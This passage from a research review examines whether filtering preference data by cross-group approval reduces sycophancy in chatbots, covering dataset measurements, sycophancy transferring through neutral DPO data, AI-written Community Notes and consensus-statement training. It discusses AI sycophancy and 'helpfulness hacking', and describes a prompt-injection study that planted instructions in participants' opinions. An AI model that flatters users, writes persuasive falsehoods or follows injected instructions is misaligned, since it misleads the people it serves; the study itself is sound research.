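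| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Agreeableness gap | Gap in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points | +2.3 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points | +2.0 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points | +0.1 points |

People had a modest tendency to choose the more agreeable answer, but most of it didn't count as inappropriate agreement. Community Alignment's gap is small partly because it has many ties, but the datasets still differ when ties are excluded. The preferred answer was then the more agreeable one in about 59% of pairs from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and in about 52% from Community Alignment.

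The kind of claim also mattered. The table below gives the agreeableness gap, in percentage points, for three kinds.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

On Chatbot Arena, people favoured agreeable answers most strongly when the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. In Community Alignment, people slightly favoured answers that pushed back. An average over a whole dataset can hide a sizeable preference for flattery on one kind of prompt.

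These measurements depend on an imperfect grader. It matched the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 test items, but three language models often differed on which of two answers was more agreeable. All three still found a positive gap in every dataset. They all found the smallest gap in Community Alignment, where their estimates ranged from 1.5 to 3.4 points.

### Why Community Alignment might differ

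Because Community Alignment's raters come from five countries, its small gap might look like evidence that diverse raters don't reward sycophancy. That may be part of the explanation, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest representative rater pools as one remedy. But the datasets differ in so many other ways that the comparison can't isolate diversity:

- **Instructions.** HH-RLHF asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Community Alignment told raters to follow their own opinions.
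- **Candidate answers.** Chatbot Arena usually compares two different chatbots. In Community Alignment, one model wrote all four answers, which may explain why so many were equally agreeable.
- **Subjects.** Users made factual claims in 92% of the HH-RLHF examples but only 59% of those from Community Alignment, which had more claims about morals and about the users themselves.

Language doesn't explain the difference, since the gap in the English part of Community Alignment was only 0.7 points. American raters favoured less agreeable answers by 14.2 points when users made contested claims about themselves, but more agreeable ones by 10.1 points when users made false factual claims. The second figure is rough because it comes from only 375 pairs, and several pairs can come from the same choice. Still, it suggests that a broad rater pool doesn't reliably prevent flattery.

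Another experiment in the same paper gives more direct evidence that instructions matter, although the judges were AI models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rules for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some of the rules rewarded agreement, including one that favoured answers that avoid correcting users' factual errors. For each value, they trained one copy of a small Llama model with rules that emphasized it and another with rules that favoured its opposite. The copies trained to emphasize the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, and the others 36.9%.

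The effect was in the same direction for all 20 values, but the researchers had picked values likely to cause sycophancy, and 20 random values had mixed effects. Human raters may also respond differently from an AI judge. Still, a developer who asks raters in every group to reward supportiveness could create the shared pressure that a bridging filter can't detect.

Filtering would also increase the share of comparisons in which agreeing with the user was right. Both groups should often prefer an answer that confirms something true, so these comparisons would pass easily, while many about contested claims would fail. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a model may learn from cases where agreement is right to associate agreement with reward more generally. They recommend checking how a dataset treats valid and invalid claims and rebalancing it before training, which a developer could do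 after filtering. They studied the choices but didn't train models on them, so the effect of rebalancing is still unknown.

### Sycophancy from data with no sycophantic answers

Rebalancing works only if the comparisons that cause sycophancy can be recognized. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a case in which they couldn't be. They studied OLMo 3, an open language model whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions. They asked each version 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged its answers with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The version before DPO switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time, and the version after DPO on about 260,000 comparisons did so 32% of the time.

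The comparisons contained no obvious examples of a model giving in to a user. Only 4% were conversations of more than one turn, and in the few where a user corrected a fact, the model wasn't rewarded for abandoning a right answer. Blank and colleagues also found that the labels didn't favour agreement in general. Of the preferred answers, 5.9% agreed with an opinion the user had expressed, compared with 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one of the two answers endorsed a false premise, it was preferred just 10.6% of the time.

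The cause seems to be which models wrote the answers. In about half of the comparisons, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred answer and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected answer. The large model gives better answers but is 22.5 times as likely to give in when challenged. DPO trains a model to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, so it pushes that model towards whatever distinguishes Qwen3-32B from Qwen3-0.6B, including sycophancy, even when no single answer displays it.

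Reversing the labels supports this explanation. This half of the data produced a sycophancy rate of 35% when the large model's answers were labeled as preferred, and 0.6% when the small model's were. Across 15 models trained on answers from different pairs of writers, the log ratio of the two writers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

Blank and colleagues used a method that looks for comparisons whose effect inside the model resembles the unwanted change, but removing the 60,000 it ranked highest didn't reduce sycophancy. A developer could also discard over 70% of the original dataset at random and see no improvement, because 75,000 comparisons were enough to produce the full effect.

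These weren't bridging filters, and the labels came from AI models or from a fixed rule about which model writes better, so the experiment doesn't show how a filter based on human agreement would perform. But a bridging filter shares a weakness with the filters that failed. It evaluates each comparison separately, and the problem appeared only in the pattern across many of them. A bridging filter might even strengthen the pattern. If a capable, sycophantic model and a weak one write the candidates, both rater groups will often prefer the capable model's clearer answers, and those comparisons will pass.

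However, a heavily filtered dataset might transfer less sycophancy because it teaches less of everything. The earlier example left 2,000 comparisons, far fewer than the 75,000 needed for the full effect. The effect also appeared with six training methods related to DPO, but the researchers didn't train a separate reward model. A reward model that learns to recognize the better writer's answers could plausibly pick up the same trait. The trained models were all small, and the researchers tested only whether they gave in on factual questions.

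The clearer practical lesson about candidate answers is that a developer should avoid letting one highly sycophantic model supply most of the winning answers. In the same training dataset, comparisons that drew on 23 models produced less than half of the full increase in sycophancy. Tülu 3, another open model trained on answers from a varied pool, became slightly less sycophantic after DPO.

### Whether outsiders reward flattery less than users

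A bridging filter needs many raters for each comparison, and only one of them can be the person who wrote the prompt. Using other raters may affect sycophancy more than the filter itself does, because they don't necessarily share the user's opinion.

In the rent control example, a user who belongs to group 1 has a 91% chance of preferring the agreeing answer, while a panel drawn equally from both groups has a 62% chance. Asking people other than the user therefore makes the comparison much less favourable to flattery, even before any filter drops it. In the business plan example, the chance falls only from 75% to 69%, because most of the preference for the flattering answer comes from a taste for encouragement that both groups share.

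Shapira and colleagues make a related prediction, the author-coupling conjecture, which they haven't tested. They expect more sycophancy when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, because a rater who shares the user's misconception will tend to prefer the answer that confirms it. They also note that raters who didn't write the prompt may still favour an answer that spares the user embarrassment.

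There is some evidence on each side. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, whether they imagined themselves in a situation or talked to a chatbot. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) similarly warns that users may approve of an answer because it agrees with them rather than because it is accurate.

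People judging answers to someone else's false belief did better in an experiment by Sharma and colleagues, who wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions. Five crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, compared an answer that convincingly supported the misconception with one that explained why it was wrong. They mostly preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. If such a misconception is equally common in both rater groups, a bridging filter would have no disagreement to detect.

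The two sets of results don't show that outsiders are less susceptible to flattery, because the studies used different prompts and answers. An answer that supports someone in a personal conflict may be appealing in a way that a false claim about nutrition isn't. Being the user also doesn't seem to be enough to produce a strong preference for agreeable answers. Chatbot Arena's users showed a clear preference for them, but Community Alignment's raters showed almost none, even though they were also judging their own conversations.

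Cheng and colleagues offer another hint that outsiders can be less indulgent, from the advice people write rather than the answers they choose. When strangers answered personal questions, 22% of their replies offered emotional validation, compared with 76% of replies from eight chatbots. In cases where the top comment on a Reddit forum had found the person at fault, the chatbots excused that person 42% of the time on average. But people may be blunter with a stranger than they would want a chatbot to be, and Cheng and colleagues don't treat the human replies as the correct standard.

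Outsiders also know less about what the user needs. Someone grieving may want comfort before advice, and a panel of strangers could mistake a comforting answer for flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues separate valid from invalid claims, which is useful here because the aim is to stop rewarding unwarranted agreement without training the model to contradict people. A developer could ask outsiders which answer would serve the user better, instead of asking them to imagine being the user, though the studies above don't compare these instructions.

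The quality of the correction also matters. Sharma and colleagues found that the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a well-written sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Raters may also mark down curt answers, and both groups could then reject a true statement because of how it is written. Including a clear, considerate correction among the candidates would give raters a better alternative to the sycophantic answer.

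A developer could also group raters by how much they tend to favour validation, inferred from their past choices, instead of by party. Praise for the weak business plan might then split the groups, in which case the filter would drop it. This works only to the extent that raters differ in their taste for validation. If nearly everyone likes the flattering answer, no grouping will split them, and the developer will need an independent check on whether the praise is deserved.

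## Systems already trained or selected on cross-group approval

No published experiment seems to have trained a reward model on bridging-filtered comparisons and then measured how polarized or sycophantic it was, though an obscure or unpublished one could exist, particularly inside a company. The available evidence comes from projects that share only some of the pipeline's four steps: collecting overlapping judgments, dividing the raters into groups, scoring for agreement, and training only on the comparisons that pass.

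Four projects come close to filtering preference data by bridging scores. *Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) chooses between AI-written fact-checking notes by predicting how raters with different viewpoints would respond. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes using such predictions as a reward for training. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot trained on principles that members of the public had voted on. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) describes filtering pairs of AI-written consensus statements before using them for DPO.

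| Project | Overlapping judgments | Divides people by viewpoint | Scores agreement across the division | Trains only on what passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, for notes | No |
| Li and colleagues (proposal) | Yes | Yes | Yes, for notes | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, for principles | Only for principles |
| Gudiño-Rosero | Opinions on the same question | No | No | Yes, but by majority rule |

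### Choosing notes with a simulated jury

De and colleagues report that for 91% of the posts with at least one proposed Community Note, none of the notes gets enough support from diverse raters to appear. In their system, a language model combines the notes already proposed for a post into many new candidates. A second model, trained on 2.1 million past ratings, predicts how an individual rater would rate each candidate. The system runs this second model for every member of a simulated jury with a range of viewpoints, turns the predicted ratings into a helpfulness score, and keeps the highest-scoring candidate.

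A simulated jury avoids the problem of too few people rating the same items. With 20 candidates and 20 jurors, the system has 400 predicted ratings, although no person has read any of the candidates. A developer could use the same method to fill in missing judgments in a preference dataset, but the bridging scores would then reflect the prediction model's errors.

De and colleagues tested the results on people, using 100 sample posts. Participants preferred the chosen note to the best existing one 75.2% of the time. In a follow-up experiment, they preferred it to an ordinary AI summary of the existing notes 61.5% of the time. The second comparison is a better measure of selection, because in the first the AI-written note also had the advantage of drawing on several human notes. On the log-odds scale, the two preferences are 1.11 and 0.47. If preferences add on this scale, as the Bradley-Terry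 model assumes, a plain summary would beat the best existing note about 65% of the time, and more than half of the system's advantage would come from summarizing. This estimate is rough because the two experiments were separate.

Some of the remaining advantage may come from how the system writes its candidate notes. To isolate the effect of cross-group approval, a researcher could choose one note with a diverse jury and one by predicted average rating, both from the same candidates, and ask people on both sides which they prefer. If the two methods usually chose the same note, the bridging score would add little.

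The selected candidate's predicted score also tends to be higher than its true score. Suppose the candidates' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, with independent prediction errors of the same spread. The candidate with the highest predicted score out of 20 will on average have a predicted score 0.26 above the mean, but a true score only 0.13 above it. With 200 candidates, the figures are 0.39 and 0.19. Choosing from more candidates still helps, but the gap between the predicted and the true score grows. Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because the writer learns to produce whatever the scoring model overrates.

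### Reinforcement learning from community feedback

Li and colleagues propose going from selection to training, in what they call *reinforcement learning from community feedback* (RLCF). Three of the nine researchers work on Community Notes. The proposal has three parts:

1. **Predict the ratings.** A reward model learns from past ratings how different types of user would rate a note.
2. **Combine them.** The system uses the predicted ratings to calculate the note's expected intercept, which is the Community Notes bridging score.
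3. **Reward the writer.** Reinforcement learning adjusts a language model so that its notes earn higher expected intercepts.

RLCF would push the writer towards notes that raters at both ends of the axis find helpful. The writer could also increase its reward by winning over a minority of the opposing side, which raised the intercept from 0.30 to 0.49 in the earlier example.

A bridging filter would discard a note that left-leaning raters like and right-leaning raters don't, whereas RLCF uses it to learn how the two sides differ. RLCF's reward model would therefore see one-sided arguments about subjects such as gun control, and could learn to score them below an answer that both sides accept. If RLCF worked, it would be good evidence for using cross-group approval as a reward, but it wouldn't show that developers should discard contested comparisons.

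RLCF could still steer a writer away from divisive subjects. The review *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) cites Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's finding that, under the bridging algorithm, accurate notes are less likely to reach "helpful" status on more polarizing subjects. It also cites a report that X never showed 74% of the accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election. Li and colleagues suggest that AI writers could prioritize posts where a note has a good chance of success. A writer that did this would probably spend more time on scams and less on elections. A chatbot can't choose its prompts, but it could learn to give evasive answers to the difficult ones.

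Li and colleagues name two risks that apply directly to chatbots. The first is "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write persuasive, apparently neutral notes that are false. The second is that every note converges on the same bland, inoffensive style. They suggest several safeguards:

- **Human raters.** AI models may write notes, but only people rate them, and AI-written notes compete with human ones in the same pool.
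- **A reward for novelty.** The writer would also earn reward for unusual styles, framings or lines of research, with human-written notes as examples.
- **Help with checking.** One AI model could attack a note's sources and logic while another defends them, leaving the human rater to judge between them.

Human rating is the strongest of these safeguards for notes, because it stops a bad note before the public sees it. It wouldn't transfer well to a chatbot, which answers each user privately and immediately. A developer could have people rate a sample of answers, but most would reach users unchecked. The novelty reward is less convincing, because although it might keep answers from all sounding the same, an unusual answer can still have little content.

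The proposal also barely addresses sycophancy. A Community Note corrects somebody else's post, so its raters usually aren't the people it contradicts. A model trained to write good notes might become better at correcting false claims in public without becoming more willing to tell users they are wrong.

Nobody seems to have reported a system trained on cross-group approval, although two projects could be mistaken for one. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a trained system also called RLCF, but its community feedback is citations. *LLUMI* (2026) uses DPO to train a model that writes supportive replies to Reddit posts. Its 4,390 comparisons pair highly upvoted comments with poorly rated ones from the same thread. In both cases the signal measures popularity and can't show whether people who usually disagree liked the same thing.

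Someone may have trained an AI note writer on Community Notes ratings without publishing a description of it. The ratings are public, so anyone who runs an AI note writer on X could do this. AI now writes many of the notes, and a May 2026 article in *Indicator* attributed half of all notes on X to eight bots.

### AI-written notes in the field

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested one such AI writer live on X. Between 1 November 2025 and 31 January 2026, the writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts users had flagged as potentially misleading. They compared these with 1,332 human-written notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. X labels AI-written notes, so raters could tell which was which.

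The researchers used bridging data to evaluate the writer, not to train it. Grok-4-fast searched for evidence, with instructions to find sources from across the political spectrum, and GPT-5-mini decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. The pipeline didn't use existing notes or ratings as inputs, but it passed each draft through ClaimOpinion, an X model that helps catch opinionated phrasing. If X trained that model on past ratings, a little bridging data may have influenced which drafts went out.

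Li and Bakker divided the raters into three groups by their position on the Community Notes axis. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, calculated from the coefficients of their statistical model, which allows for differences between individual notes and raters.

| Raters | Human-written notes | AI-written notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.754 | 0.849 | +0.095 |
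| Neutral | 0.785 | 0.883 | +0.098 |
| Right-leaning | 0.726 | 0.738 | +0.012 |

All three groups rated the AI-written notes higher on average, but right-leaning raters rated them only 0.012 higher. That group was the least satisfied with both kinds of note, so a bridging score based on the least satisfied group would also rise by only 0.012. An average over the three groups would rise by about 0.07.

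Another version of the model treats the raters' position *f* as a continuous number, negative for the left and positive for the right. It estimates the advantage of AI-written notes as

$$0.104 - 0.087f - 0.190f^2$$

The curve is positive between about −1 on the left and 0.55 on the right, and negative beyond those points. The strongest right-wing raters may therefore have preferred the human notes. But a curve of this shape can fit badly at the extremes, so the exact points where it crosses zero are uncertain.

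The sources cited in the notes might explain part of the difference. The AI writer cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes and the BBC in 4.2%. Human writers cited them in 1.6% and 1.1%, and relied much more on posts on X. Earlier work on Community Notes found a second division among raters that seems to reflect trust in institutions such as mainstream news outlets. Li and Bakker didn't test whether that division affected their results.

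X published 13.07% of the AI-written notes and 18.02% of the human ones. This comparison is unfair to the AI writer because it could start only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes collected a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for human notes. With scores recalculated using only raters who had rated every note on a post, AI-written notes had slightly higher bridging scores (0.21 against 0.18). The difference in the share that would have been published was not statistically significant.

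They also compared ratings from people who had judged both an AI-written note and a human-written one on the same post. In 71.0% of 21,978 such cases, the rater gave both notes the same rating. The AI-written note was rated higher in 15.8% of cases and the human-written note in 13.2%. A developer who wanted to turn existing ratings into comparisons would therefore lose most of the data to ties before applying a bridging filter. A scale with more than three points would help, as would asking raters directly which note is better.

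Raters were more likely to say the AI-written notes had good sources and less likely to call them argumentative. But in 36.6% of the less favourable ratings of AI-written notes, raters said the note wasn't needed, compared with 25.7% for human notes. This often happened when the writer mistook a joke or an opinion for a factual claim. Approval from both sides depends partly on recognizing when a correction isn't needed, which a chatbot trained to correct its users would also have to learn.

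Several other AI note writers rely on instructions. CrowdNotes+, from *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), gives a model snippets of evidence and prompts it to write a specific, objective and verifiable note. *GitSearch* (2026) prompts a model to write a neutral note with proper citations, then uses another model to compare the result with a human-written note that raters found helpful.

The field study suggests that any bridging filter should have to beat a simple prompt. A developer can get fairly broad approval just by telling an existing model to use sources from across the spectrum and avoid opinion. PARETO's balanced answers, which did best with opposing sides, also came from a prompt. An experiment that compared a filtered reward model only with an unfiltered one would not show whether a few sentences of instruction work as well as either.

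### Principles that both sides accept

Huang and colleagues used cross-group approval to choose the rules for judging a chatbot's answers. About 1,000 Americans used Polis to propose principles for the chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The researchers turned the statements with support across opinion groups into a written list of principles, called a "constitution". An AI model then used the constitution to pick the better answer in each pair, and the researchers trained the chatbot on those choices.

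This is probably the closest thing to a complete bridging pipeline that ends in a trained model. It also takes far less human effort than filtering comparisons, because people have to agree on a few dozen principles instead of thousands of pairs of answers. The chatbot it produced showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, while the two reflected similar political views.

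The second result counts against the idea that cross-group approval reduces partisan lean, but it is weak evidence about a bridging filter. People on opposite sides can both support a principle such as "be fair and balanced" and still disagree about which answer on abortion is balanced. The AI judge has to choose between the answers in every pair, so its own political lean can enter the training data. With a bridging filter, people judge the answers themselves, and the filter would discard the pair if they disagreed.

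### Consensus statements

Two earlier projects trained models to write statements that a small group of people could agree on. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) used a reward model to predict how much each person in the group would agree with a candidate statement, then combined the predictions to rank the candidates. The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues published in 2024, extended this approach to several rounds. Groups of about five people in the UK wrote their opinions, chose an AI-written statement, criticized it and chose a final version. According to Gudiño-Rosero, participants preferred the AI-written statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them better at reflecting minority views.

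Both projects kept contested comparisons. They modelled people individually and combined their approval afterwards, so a statement that divided the group still helped the model learn what each person wanted. The projects show that a model trained on individual approval can help people find common ground, but their setting is easier than a chatbot's because everyone whose approval counts is present when five people write a joint statement. A chatbot has to answer users it knows almost nothing about, and its developer needs rater groups because the raters represent everyone else.

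Gudiño-Rosero reused the opinions from the Habermas Machine experiment to study sabotage. He replaced one participant's opinion with an instruction to the model, such as to ignore the others and argue for Scottish independence. To make comparison pairs for DPO, he had a small Llama model write one consensus statement from the honest opinions and another from the sabotaged set. He kept a pair only if the two statements took different positions and the honest one matched the majority. He then used DPO to train the model to prefer the honest statement.

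The filter therefore enforces majority rule, which is close to the opposite of bridging. If three participants support a policy and two oppose it, the preferred statement is the one that supports it, and no human chose between the statements. The result is the same whether or not the two opponents belong to a group that usually disagrees with the other three.

He measured how often an attack changed the position of the consensus statement. Without a defence, it did so in 57.9% of cases. DPO combined with two other security techniques reduced this to 46–47%. A different method, which removed suspicious opinions, summarized the rest and trained the model to count the participants' positions before writing, reduced it to 20.2%. These results are useful to anyone building a consensus tool, but he didn't test whether agreement between groups makes better training data.

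The attacks were most effective when opinion was closely divided. Instructions to support a policy changed 79.2% of originally ambiguous statements to agreement, compared with 58% of statements that had opposed the policy. A developer who has a model write balanced candidates from raters' comments should check the comments for instructions, especially on contested subjects.

Filtering by agreement between models has a similar limitation, because two reward models can agree on an answer when they share a bias. Liu and colleagues, who built the Skywork reward models, checked their automated filter against human judgments. People agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of its reversals, compared with 69% and 57% for a filter based on a single older reward model. The improvement is large, but it measures how well the filter matches human judgment in general, not agreement across groups.

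### Learning what the groups share

A developer can also look for common ground without discarding any training data. MaxMin-RLHF trains a separate reward model for each group, then trains the chatbot to do as well as possible for whichever group is least satisfied. Suppose one way of answering questions about guns earns an average reward of 2 from the first group and −1 from the second, while another way earns 0.5 and 0.4. MaxMin-RLHF favours the latter because its lower reward is 0.4 rather than −1. This applies the idea of the lowest-share score to the chatbot's behaviour instead of to the training data.

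Identifying the worse-off group requires rewards that are comparable across groups, which Bradley-Terry scores aren't. Adding 3 to all of one group's scores would fit that group's choices equally well but could change which group looks worse off. A developer would have to set a common reference point, for example by setting each group's average reward for the original chatbot to zero.

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) identifies another weakness of MaxMin-RLHF, which performs poorly when the least satisfied group is a minority. A reward model trained only on a small group's comparisons has little data to learn from. The paper's method learns traits common to the choices of several groups, instead of learning each group's preferences from scratch. The paper reports win rates up to 20% higher than those of MaxMin-RLHF.

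A model with shared traits is the closest trained alternative to what a bridging filter is meant to do. It can estimate what the groups have in common from all the comparisons, including the contested ones. It needs to know each rater's group but doesn't need several raters per comparison. However, a win rate measures how often a judge prefers one model's answers to another's, so it doesn't show whether the shared traits include a partisan lean, or a taste for flattery common to all the groups.
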